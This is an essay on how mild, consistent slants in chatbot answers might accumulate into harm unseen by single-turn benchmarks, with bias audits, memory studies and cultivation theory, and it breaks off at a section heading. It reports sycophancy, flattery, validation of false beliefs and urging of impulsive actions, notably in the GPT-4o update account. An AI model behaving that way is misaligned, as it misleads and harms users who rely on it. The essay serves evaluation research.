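# Cumulative low-level exposure as a model of harm in evaluating conversational AI

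## What the cumulative-exposure model claims

The cumulative-exposure model claims that a chatbot could harm someone without ever giving a bad answer. Many mild answers that lean the same way, read by the same person over weeks or years, could shift what that person believes or does, even if a reviewer would approve every one of them. Developers mostly check chatbots' safety by looking at answers one at a time, so if the model is right, they could miss this kind of harm. Television researchers made a similar claim decades ago in the cultivation hypothesis, which holds that long-term viewing shifts people's beliefs about the world towards the world on the screen.

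In an invented example, a student asks a chatbot for advice every evening from September to the end of February. There is usually one question about work, such as whether engineering is worth it for someone who is barely passing, and one about people, such as why a friend took two days to reply. The chatbot gives about 360 answers, all of them accurate and kind. But whenever the student could either stay with something difficult or leave it, the chatbot gives the reasons for leaving first and spends a little more time on them. This is framing, which means choosing what to stress, what to leave out and which words to use, without stating anything false. A sensible relative might have given any one of these answers. By March the student has dropped engineering, sees less of two friends, and expects people who disappoint once to do it again.

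The chatbot may or may not have contributed to this. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical student who talks to an AI companion daily for several months. Every response passes standard safety evaluations, but the student's decisions and emotional dependence gradually change.

### How developers test a chatbot

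The usual test uses a single-turn benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts that a chatbot answers once each, in a fresh conversation every time. A prompt is the text a user would type. A judge, either a person or another language model, uses written rules to mark each answer acceptable or not. The tester then compares the share of answers that broke the rules with a pass mark.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a prominent one. It covers twelve categories of hazard and grades systems from Poor to Excellent on a five-step scale, based on their share of rule-breaking responses (MLCommons, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*). MLCommons grades each system relative to a reference model, which it builds from the two best performers among small models that anyone can download. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists several leading models at Good or Very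 Good under ordinary use, so the student's chatbot could easily be one that passes. MLCommons acknowledges that each test in version 1.0 consists of one human prompt and one machine response, and that the benchmark leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, such as bias.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the scoring, and developers look for requests that are likely to go wrong. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results on challenging requests from real use and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also checks for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. A question about a friend's slow reply is unlikely to be included in such a set, and if it were, the chatbot would pass by answering politely.

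Developers also run multi-turn tests, which score a whole conversation of several exchanges, usually within one session (a single uninterrupted conversation between a user and a chatbot). In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a multi-turn test on election integrity for Claude Opus 5 and counted borderline responses as well as failed ones, so that milder faults were also recorded. Single-turn and multi-turn results can differ. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests slightly worse than other recent Claude models in single-turn tests but roughly matched Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

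Even so, these conversations can be very short compared with six months of evening conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for social chat, stops at five turns and says that long-term patterns of interaction call for longitudinal analysis of real users. A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or years.

### The five premises

To get from mild answers to a harm that the tests miss, the argument needs all of the following.

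1. **The answers lean one way, each too mildly to fail a test.** A mild lean that shows across many answers is a slant. In the student's case it is the extra room for reasons to leave.
2. **The same person meets the lean repeatedly.** Each occasion is one exposure. The dose is how many exposures a person receives in a given time, weighted by how strong each is.
3. **The effects add up faster than they fade.** Later exposures have to add to an effect that has not yet faded, which is what accumulation means.
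4. **The resulting change is a harm by a stated standard.** A changed mind is not enough, since good advice changes minds too.
5. **Tests of single answers cannot reveal it, while studies over time can.**

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. The chatbot might favour leaving on Monday and staying on Tuesday, so that the leans cancel. The student might take most such questions to a flatmate and bring the chatbot only a few. Each answer's influence might fade by the next morning, so that nothing has accumulated by the three-hundredth. Leaving engineering may have been a good decision. A better benchmark might detect the harm without anyone having to wait until March, which would make the harm much easier to find but no less real. The following sections examine each premise separately, because evidence for one (that chatbots have slants, say) is not evidence for another (that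 a slant's effect lasts until next week).

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace one kind of lean in an AI's answers to training. Developers ask raters to choose between candidate responses, then train the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. Raters judge on the spot, so a comforting answer has an advantage over one that would serve the user better later. Their example is a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and is repeatedly told that the other person is probably just busy. Anderson and colleagues grant that this answer is fine on its own. They argue that, repeated over weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, and that no single-turn evaluation would penalise it.

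That gives the first premise a plausible cause but supports the third less well. The romantic-signals case is a thought experiment, and a study would need to measure whether the twentieth reassurance adds anything to the nineteenth. As a remedy, Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that developers train and evaluate for long-term well-being, with follow-up questions to users days or weeks after a conversation.

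### Three harms that resemble it

A chatbot that tells someone with diabetes to stop taking insulin does harm with one severe answer. Single-turn benchmarks suit this kind of harm well because a judge can find the fault in the answer itself. Repeating such an answer does not by itself make it a case of cumulative exposure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) illustrates guidance that accumulates with a support chatbot for people with eating disorders, which its operator suspended after users reported repeated recommendations about weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. But advice to cut calories should fail review the first time it is given to someone with an eating disorder, so the incident looks more like a series of severe answers than a slant.

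Escalation within one long conversation is easy to confuse with cumulative low-level exposure. Anderson and colleagues retell a press account of a user whose speculative late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story over days of continuous use. The assistant kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites related work by Nicholls and colleagues on delusional beliefs, in which models handled the same content safely in brief exchanges, but the risk rose as the conversation history grew.

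In cases like these, the chatbot's answers get worse during the conversation, so a multi-turn test can catch the problem by scoring the later ones. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) does this for bias by measuring the proportion of biased responses at each turn. The paper defines multi-turn bias as something that "accumulates or re-emerges", which sounds like the cumulative-exposure model but refers to a build-up in the chatbot's answers. In the student's case, any build-up would be in the student, and the chatbot can be exactly as mild in February as it was in September.

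A rare error that reaches many people once each is a different case. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of the rule-breaking requests in its single-turn tests, which leaves 1.24%. If a million people each sent one such request and the rate held, about 12,400 of them would get a harmful answer. (The test requests were violations by design, so this is not an estimate for ordinary questions.) That could be a great deal of harm, but it wouldn't be cumulative, because each person would have only one exposure. A single-turn benchmark measures the failure rate, and multiplying that rate by the number of users gives a fair first estimate of the number of bad answers. The same calculation gives zero for the student, who had 360 exposures but received no failed answers.

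### Who has argued for it

The fullest statements of the model in AI evaluation are position papers, which argue for a programme of research and report no experiments of their own. Mitchell and colleagues and a later paper by Li, Jiang and Liu both cite the same three-week study of sycophantic (overly agreeable) chatbots and the same four-week study of extended chatbot use, so their agreement is weaker support for the model than it might seem.

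Ibrahim and colleagues gave the argument its vocabulary. They use "interaction harms" to mean gradual changes in behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated interaction, even though each response may look benign. They write that most existing evaluations score individual responses, and that those covering several turns often assume a user with malicious intent, which the student does not have. They also object that a standard set of prompts stands in for one universal user, although people differ and chatbots adapt to each user. Their most fundamental objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge can establish that a response contains manipulative language without establishing whether that language changed anyone's decision.

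How repetition causes harm gets less attention. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a single biased answer may matter little, but that subtle bias across many interactions could shape how someone makes hiring decisions. They cite no experiment for this. Their category of interaction harms is wider than cumulative exposure because it also includes behaviours that a chatbot shows only after several turns, which belong with escalation.

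Ibrahim and colleagues propose replacing static tests with evaluations that start from what users are trying to do. These evaluations would include users who intend no harm but are harmed themselves, such as someone who relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and delays seeing a professional. Evaluators would then measure effects on the user as well as assess the AI's text. They could use a questionnaire on regret about a decision, count the queries a user makes, or record whether someone donates money after the AI recommends it.

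They remark that once experiments with people have tied a pattern in the answers to a harm, evaluators may be able to reuse that pattern as a quick static test. Single-answer tests might therefore screen for the cause of a cumulative harm after someone else has discovered it. The fifth premise, that such tests "cannot reveal it", is too strong if read strictly. The defensible version is that no score on answers can establish an effect on people unless a study of people supports it.

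Mitchell and colleagues, a team led from Google, write for natural language processing researchers about longitudinal effects, which they define as impacts that grow, or only appear, with longer use. They sort the risks into four kinds.

| Kind of risk | An example | Why it takes time to show |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective (feelings and relationships) | Emotional reliance on a chatbot that gets in the way of human relationships | Appears only under sustained use, as social habits shift |
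| Cognitive | Loss of a skill that the user has handed over | The skill wastes for want of practice, which no single session shows |
| Epistemic (beliefs and opinions) | Gradual movement of political or moral views | Very small shifts compound over many sessions |
| Clinical | Compulsive use | The rate and degree of use climb over time |

The epistemic kind is nearest to the student's case. Some of the others don't require a slant, because perfectly balanced answers would also leave a skill unused. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspect that people who grow used to instant, compliant replies also come to treat conversation with other people as a tool. That harm would come from repetition, whichever way the answers lean. A study that finds harm from months of chatbot use therefore doesn't by itself show that a slant caused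 it.

To show why elapsed time matters, Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who gives ten signals of poor mental health. Ten signals in a single conversation may reflect curiosity or an exploratory talk about the subject, while one a week for ten weeks may indicate a person at higher risk. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a system that judges time by the volume of text cannot distinguish them. The example is a good argument for keeping track of dates, but it doesn't show that chatbots cause the trouble, because the signals come from the user and what the chatbot's answers contributed is left open.

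Mitchell and colleagues ask their field for measures of how people's behaviour shifts with chatbot use, datasets that follow conversations over long periods, and training methods that reduce bad long-term outcomes. They also compare controlled trials, field studies and simulated users as ways to gather the data. They would treat the model as an intervention and give personality questionnaires to the people who use it, whereas some researchers give the questionnaires to the model itself, as if it were the patient.

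*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) is the most careful of the position papers. It defines accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through the "repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback" of interactions between users and AI. Li and colleagues imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and avoids prohibited content. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account and learns which explanations the user accepts. They state explicitly that this is an illustration, not evidence that it happens in every system.

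Their account also emphasizes feedback, which the five premises do not require. A reply shapes the user's next question, which shapes the next reply, and they hypothesize that memory across sessions may tighten this loop. The student's chatbot would fit the model even without memory or adaptation, as long as it leaned the same way every evening. If feedback does operate, it would raise the dose over time and make the third premise easier to satisfy.

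Li and colleagues' Trajectory Neglect Thesis holds that safety work that concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents will underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. In their view, finding no unacceptable response in a sample does not show that the system is safe for sustained use.

The model's proponents also warn against assuming that repeated AI use is harmful. In their view, social media research suggests mechanisms to investigate but does not justify that assumption. Advice is meant to change what people believe and do, so such changes are not harmful in themselves, and some studies found that AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness. Anyone who alleges harm therefore has to specify the adverse outcome first and then examine its relation to AI use. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing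 to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* mentions two suicides after weeks or months of intensive companion-chatbot use but cautions that such accounts do not establish causation.

Li and colleagues would test systems by varying conditions that a fresh-conversation benchmark holds fixed: how often a topic recurs, the order in which the user discloses things, the length of pauses between sessions, and whether memory is on. Simulated users can help explore these patterns, but claims about consequences for people need evidence from people. The objection they take most seriously is that such research is expensive and could delay useful products. They answer that the evidence should match the role the product is meant to fill. A tool for one isolated task does not need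 months of follow-up, but a company that sells a persistent personal adviser should be able to say which people it studied, how the system was configured, and how long the study lasted.

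## Mild slants in chatbot answers and what single-turn benchmarks miss

A chatbot can lean slightly in the same direction in every answer and still have zero failures on a single-turn benchmark. Suppose a judge scores the chatbot's 360 answers to the student for bias on a scale from 0 to 10, and an answer fails if it scores 7 or more. If every answer scores 2, the failure rate is zero, the same as for a perfectly balanced chatbot.

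The developer could report the average score instead, which would distinguish a chatbot that scores 2 from one that scores 0. But a chatbot that favours leaving on Monday and staying on Tuesday would also average 2, because the scale measures the strength of a lean but not its direction. To detect a slant, the judge would have to give, say, +2 for a lean towards leaving and −2 for a lean towards staying, so that opposite leans cancel.

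Some slants can't be scored from a single answer. There is nothing wrong with a bedtime story about a brave boy, but the judge can't tell from that story whether the chatbot writes about brave girls just as often. That kind of slant exists only in how often each kind of answer comes up over many attempts.

### Matched prompts

Testers can still measure such a slant with single answers. They write two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "son" instead of "daughter", put each to the chatbot many times in fresh conversations, and count how often some feature appears in the answers. Any two answers may differ by chance, but if the feature stays more common in the answers to one prompt over enough repetitions, the changed detail must be responsible. Anthropic uses a method of this type, which it calls Paired Prompts, and has reported political-bias results for each of its models since Claude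 Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025.

Benchmark prompts have to resemble what people really ask. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short, artificial tests of gender bias with three realistic writing tasks (bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises) on seven models. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was also least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as chance would predict. A good score on a sentence-completion test is therefore weak evidence about the advice a chatbot would give a student.

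### How many prompts a faint slant takes

Suppose a chatbot puts the reasons for leaving first in 52% of its answers, where an even-handed one would do so in 50%. The number of prompts a tester needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004 = 4,900

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, the chance that the tester would wrongly report a lean in an even-handed chatbot. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or a four-in-five chance of detecting a real lean of this size. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome at 50%, and the 0.02 is the lean itself. Because the formula divides by the square of the lean, detecting a lean half as large takes four times as many prompts, or 19,600. A tester who compares two versions of a prompt with each other, rather than with a known 50%, needs about 9,800 answers to each version to detect a difference of 0.02, because chance affects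 both results.

Over six months, a 52% lean would give the student about 187 answers that put leaving first and 173 that put staying first. A test on those 360 answers would have about a 12% chance of detecting the lean, so the student could reread the whole history without noticing it.

Detecting a faint slant takes thousands of prompts. The slant in the student's story is much easier to detect because that chatbot puts the reasons for leaving first every time. An even-handed chatbot would do that ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so ten or twenty prompts would be enough, provided someone had thought to count which reasons came first. The hard part of detecting a consistent slant like this is guessing what to count.

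The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when questions come in related groups, such as several about the same passage, the true margin of error can be more than three times what the formula gives. Compensating for a margin three times as wide would take nine times as many prompts.

If a tester asks 49 questions a hundred times each, the sample size is still 49, not 4,900. Miller advises averaging the repeated answers to each question and treating the question as the unit of analysis. Repetition reduces the randomness from the chatbot's wording, but not from the tester's choice of questions.

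Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to get steadier results. A model that gives a particular one-word answer 52% of the time would give it every time at a temperature of zero, which would make a slight lean look absolute.

### Three audits of generated stories

Stories suit this method because a request for one leaves much open. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models for short bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. They varied the storyteller (12 roles, such as mother or grandfather) and the family's country of origin (35 countries), and repeated every combination five times. After removing refusals and broken outputs, they searched the remaining 62,873 stories for words from published dictionaries of agency (acting and achieving) and communion (warmth and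 connection), and counted them.

Agency words were 8.5% more frequent in the stories for sons, and communion words were 6.7% less frequent. The agency rate rose from 32.1 to 34.9 words per thousand, a difference of about 0.4 of a word in a 150-word story, which is too small for a parent to notice. Yet the balance of agency to communion words shifted in the same direction in all 15 models with enough usable stories, and in 14 of them the shift was larger than chance would explain.

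Repetition mattered because GPT-4.1's difference in agency words was so small that it changed sign between the five rounds, even though each round had roughly 800 stories. Its difference in communion words had the same direction in all five.

Word counts are only a rough measure of a story's content. When three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs of stories, their judgements followed the word counts fairly well for communion (a rank correlation of 0.67) but weakly for agency (0.25, with zero inside the margin of error). The finding is therefore better supported as a claim about vocabulary than about what the heroes do. GPT Astra-6, a language model, judged the same pairs by the same criteria and agreed poorly with the reviewers, which suggests that benchmarks relying on a model to detect mild slants may be unreliable.

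Muthukumarana and colleagues write in their conclusion that such stereotyping "would have gradual effects on children". Their study did not include children, and they acknowledge elsewhere that their results do not establish psychological harm or show that models stereotype more than human authors do.

A model's slant also depends on what the user asks for. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected 148,082 children's stories from five models and measured the male share of gendered words minus the female share. When the prompt asked only for a simple story, the gap for GPT-4o was 0.43, so about 72% of the gendered words were male. When the prompt also named one character trait or type of ending, the gap fell to 0.28. Traits that psychologists class as feminine stereotypes shifted the stories towards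 female characters, and masculine ones shifted them towards male characters. The smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, leaned very slightly female when asked for a simple story and male once the prompt named a trait. Two parents using the same chatbot could therefore get stories with different slants if they phrase their requests differently.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) found a gender slant that consisted largely of gender-neutral answers, which look especially fair. They had six models write 23,800 continuations of a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt left open. The models avoided giving the animal a gender in 57.2% of the stories, made it male in 40.6% and made it female in 2.2%. In an earlier survey with almost the same prompt, 1,327 people made the animal male in 39.8% of their stories and female in 13.4%.

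A test that looked only for too many male heroes would find little difference between the models and the people. The survey used only stories set at a river, and in the models' river stories the male share was 31.6% and the female share 2.8%. Compared with the human stories, the models' stories had lost about a fifth of the male animals and four-fifths of the female ones. A reviewer would have no reason to reject any single story about a bear called "it". (The people were readers of one online magazine who chose to take part, so they are a rough baseline.)

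### OpenAI's tests of names and politics

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) applied matched prompts to real conversations. They took the first message of a chat and generated answers to it for users with different names. They borrowed the idea from social science, where a well-known experiment found that employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names.

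A language model then judged whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Chance alone can produce either that pair or its reverse, so the researchers subtracted the reversed cases. Across random English prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs for every model tested. When asked to write a story, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task.

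They also looked for milder differences, such as simpler language for one group, and could detect these only across several thousand chats. Small changes in wording could remove a difference. One user asked for "5" projects in "ECE", which the model took to mean either education or engineering, and the mix of the two differed between two user names. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix became the same for both names.

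Users can't easily notice these differences, because a user named Mary never sees the answer given to a user named John. The method is also limited to the first message, because a different first answer could change what the user wrote next.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. One kind, asymmetric coverage, is close to framing: it means stressing one view or omitting others where several are legitimate. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. The bias scores of its GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than those of their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138.

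This is clearly better than a pass mark because a mild lean raises the score. But the scale starts at zero and doesn't record direction, so the same average could come from leans that all favour one party or from leans that cancel out. The results by prompt type are slightly more informative, showing that charged liberal prompts drew answers away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

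OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. That total includes responses such as recipes and computer code, so the rate for political answers alone could be much higher. If, hypothetically, one answer in 200 dealt with politics, 0.01% of all answers could be as much as 2% of the political ones.

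### From a rate per answer to a frequent user

The table converts these rates into what someone would receive from one answer of the relevant kind each day for a year.

| Audit | Rate per answer | Over 365 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Muthukumarana and colleagues, stories for a son or daughter | 34.9 against 32.1 agency words per thousand | About 1,910 agency words for a son and 1,760 for a daughter, in 150-word stories |
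| Finkley and colleagues, animal stories | 2.2% female, 40.6% male | 8 female heroes and 148 male ones |
| Eloundou and colleagues, all tasks | Under 0.1% of pairs | Fewer than one stereotyped difference |
| Eloundou and colleagues, stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Above 2% of pairs | More than seven |
| OpenAI, political bias in all traffic | Under 0.01% | Almost certainly none |

The accuracy of the multiplication depends on how closely the audit's prompts match the user's. The figures for stories are averages over several models, and most people use one or two. A family that used Mistral Medium, whose stories had a female animal only 0.2% of the time, would get fewer than one such story a year. The last row applies to someone with average habits. Using the invented figure above, a person who discussed politics every evening could get about seven biased answers a year.

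A low rate of flagged answers also doesn't rule out a slant too mild for the grader to flag. Even an accurate count measures only exposure. Whether encountering 148 male bears and rabbits changes what a child expects of girls depends on how people learn from repeated mild cues, which none of these audits measured.

### Slants that grow with use

All the tests so far begin with an empty context. The context is the text a model works from when it answers, including the earlier conversation and any notes the product has saved about the user. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), the researcher Jiayi Geng points out that benchmarks typically reset the model between prompts, which hides any change from accumulated context.

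Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how models' stances change by asking them the same questions before and after a long task. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its stance on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stance 54.7% of the time. The models usually moved towards the politics of what they had read. Removing the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently weaken the shift, so the general tone of a long text may matter as well as its arguments.

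Some tasks had much less effect. GPT-5's stated views shifted by only 1.7% when it did its own web research instead of reading whole books. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately after the tasks, so how long they last is unknown.

Ordinary use can have a similar effect on how agreeable a chatbot is. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, based on Reddit posts in which users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model failed to suggest that the person had done anything wrong. With no context, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

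A short memory profile of the student raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it much less for these three models. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile had more effect than the information in it. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the conversations, so developers can evidently avoid the problem. Some models became more agreeable even after unrelated text. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

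The same study found that when models could infer a student's politics, their explanations of policy moved towards that student's views. If liberal users get slightly liberal answers and conservative users get slightly conservative ones, the slants can cancel out in an average over users, even though each user keeps getting answers that lean one way. A tester using matched prompts without a user's history would miss this, however often they repeated the prompts.

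Personalisation can make a chatbot more compliant in some respects and less in others. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalisation increased emotional validation and hedging on open-ended questions, but reduced acceptance of the user's framing.

Memory systems, which extract short notes from past conversations and insert them into later ones, seem to be a particular weak point. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question and counted how often it switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full earlier conversation in its context, and 41.2% of the time with notes from a memory system called Mem0.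 On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

Bensal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the extraction step, which tends to keep what the user claimed and drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate notes also helped models correct their own errors, so switching memory off would remove that benefit. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an assistant ignores, limits, updates or uses a stored memory as the situation requires.

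*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a build-up over time. The researchers ran six models with three memory designs through 100 simulated exchanges, and rewrote up to 30% of the user's messages to include a prejudice. For example, a message might keep its original exam question but blame a personal setback on some group. Every 20 exchanges, they tested the model on decisions such as predicting a salary, using a set of 3,776 items in which only a person's group changed. They measured the spread between the average scores of different groups on a scale from 0 to 100, which would be zero for a fair model.

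After 80 exchanges at the highest rate of prejudice, the spread had grown by 5.65 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the memory system Mem0, but by only 0.72 for Claude Haiku 3 with the same system. Ma and colleagues describe the closed commercial models as nearly flat overall. One exception was Claude Haiku 3 with a different memory system, LangMem, where the spread grew by 2.43 points, slightly more than for DeepSeek-V3.1 with LangMem. Prejudice about one group often increased unfairness towards others too.

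Developers have some ways to counter this. Ma and colleagues had a separate model label suspicious memories before the main model used them, which roughly halved the growth in bias when the labelling model was capable. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried periodic grounding prompts in simulated 12-turn conversations. The chatbot endorsed fewer unsupported beliefs with the prompts, but the pilot had only nine simulated users and relied on automated judges.

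### Drift in the chatbot and change in the user

In all these experiments, the chatbot changed. Drift means that a chatbot answers the same question differently after a period of use, which is separate from any change in the user. A test for drift would have found nothing in the student's chatbot, while another user could ignore an assistant that grew steadily more prejudiced. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, the prejudice originally came from the user's side, and no person read the answers.

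Drift still matters to the cumulative-exposure model because, like feedback, it could raise the dose over time. Users may also find a slant harder to recognise when it comes from their own views.

Most of these studies still scored single answers, but they differed from an ordinary benchmark in what they put into the context beforehand. A developer could also run matched prompts after a realistic history of use, without waiting to see how users are affected. Realistic histories are hard to get, however. Jain and colleagues needed two weeks and 38 volunteers to collect theirs, and simulated histories are easier to produce but may not resemble real ones. With good histories, tests of single answers could measure even a slant that grows, but measuring its effect on people would still require studying them.

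### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A slant can get through a full set of checks, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

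Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked how a small number of users rated and used the new version and whether they preferred it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

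The GPT‑4o update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

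The episode is limited evidence for the cumulative-exposure model, because the slant was strong enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days, and a single-turn benchmark for sycophancy might well have detected it. OpenAI's release process did not include one, but the company has since said it is adding such evaluations. The user trial is more troubling because it involved real people and still gave a misleading result. It measured whether they liked the answers, and a milder version of the same slant could have passed just as easily while giving users less reason to complain afterwards.

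## Cultivation theory: long-term television viewing and beliefs about the world

The cultivation hypothesis came out of a research project that George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, began in 1967 with a study of television violence for a US national commission. Other researchers at the time ran experiments on single programmes. They showed one group a violent film and another something harmless, then compared the groups' behaviour.

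Gerbner wanted to know how years of television affect a whole population, and he believed that experiments could not show this. *Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) gives three reasons. An experiment needs a control group that has not had the treatment, but nearly every American watched television, and for decades three networks had shared over 90% of the evening audience. Experiments are also designed to detect change, while the main effect of years of viewing might be to keep people's beliefs as they are. Finally, watching one film in a laboratory is not much like ordinary viewing at home.

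Gerbner and colleagues expected television's influence to come from patterns common to most programmes, such as which kinds of people get hurt, so they had little interest in particular episodes. They preferred the word "cultivation" to "effect", and doubted that the idea of a cause, borrowed from laboratory science, fully applied to something so pervasive. But the claim that television makes people more fearful is still a causal one, and much of the later argument is about whether the data support it.

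### How Gerbner measured it

The group's research plan began with the companies that make television. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* describes this stage as a study of the pressures that affect how media messages are selected, produced and distributed. According to Callanan and Rosenberger's *Cultivation Theory* (2017), the group concluded that American broadcasters needed large audiences to make a profit, so they aimed at the white middle class and produced very similar programmes. The rest of the method relies on this similarity, because if every channel carries the same pattern, a researcher can use hours of viewing as the dose without knowing what anyone watched.

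Next came the content. Each year the group taped a week of network drama, which added up to 1,674 programmes by 1979. Between 12 and 16 coders trained for about four weeks to recognise physical violence, including accidents and cartoon violence but not idle threats or verbal abuse. Two pairs of coders worked through every programme independently, and the group calculated how far they agreed:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

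The result is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. For the items in the group's violence index, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.86. The index itself is a sum:

violence index = %P + 2(R/P) + 2(R/H) + %V + %K

Here %P is the percentage of programmes with any violence, R/P and R/H are the numbers of violent episodes per programme and per hour, and %V and %K are the percentages of leading characters involved in violence and in killing. The index was 174 in 1979, close to its 13-year average of 178. About 80% of programmes contained violence. Viewers had therefore been getting much the same message for over a decade, as the theory requires.

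Finally, the group compared viewers. They wrote survey questions that each had one answer closer to the world on television and another closer to official statistics. One question was whether about 1 in 100 or about 10 in 100 people are involved in some kind of violence in any given week. The "television answer" is 10 in 100, because 64% of major characters and 30% of all characters in television drama from 1969 to 1976 committed or suffered violence. The official figure for the United States in 1970 was 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people.

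The comparison is rougher than it looks because the 0.32 figure covers a whole year. That is about 0.006 per 100 people per week, so the supposedly realistic answer of 1 in 100 is more than 150 times too high. Gerbner and colleagues also mention a survey that found 3.3 violent crimes a year per 100 people over the age of 12, or about 0.06 a week. By either figure, respondents who choose 1 in 100 overestimate the risk, though by less than those who choose the higher answer.

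In a 1979 national survey, heavy viewers gave the television answer more often than light viewers. (The group usually counted more than four hours a day as heavy and less than two as light.) But the gap depended on income. Among people with low incomes, 84% of both heavy and light viewers gave the television answer. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers gave it, while the figure for heavy viewers was close to 84%.

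### Estimates, attitudes and differences between groups

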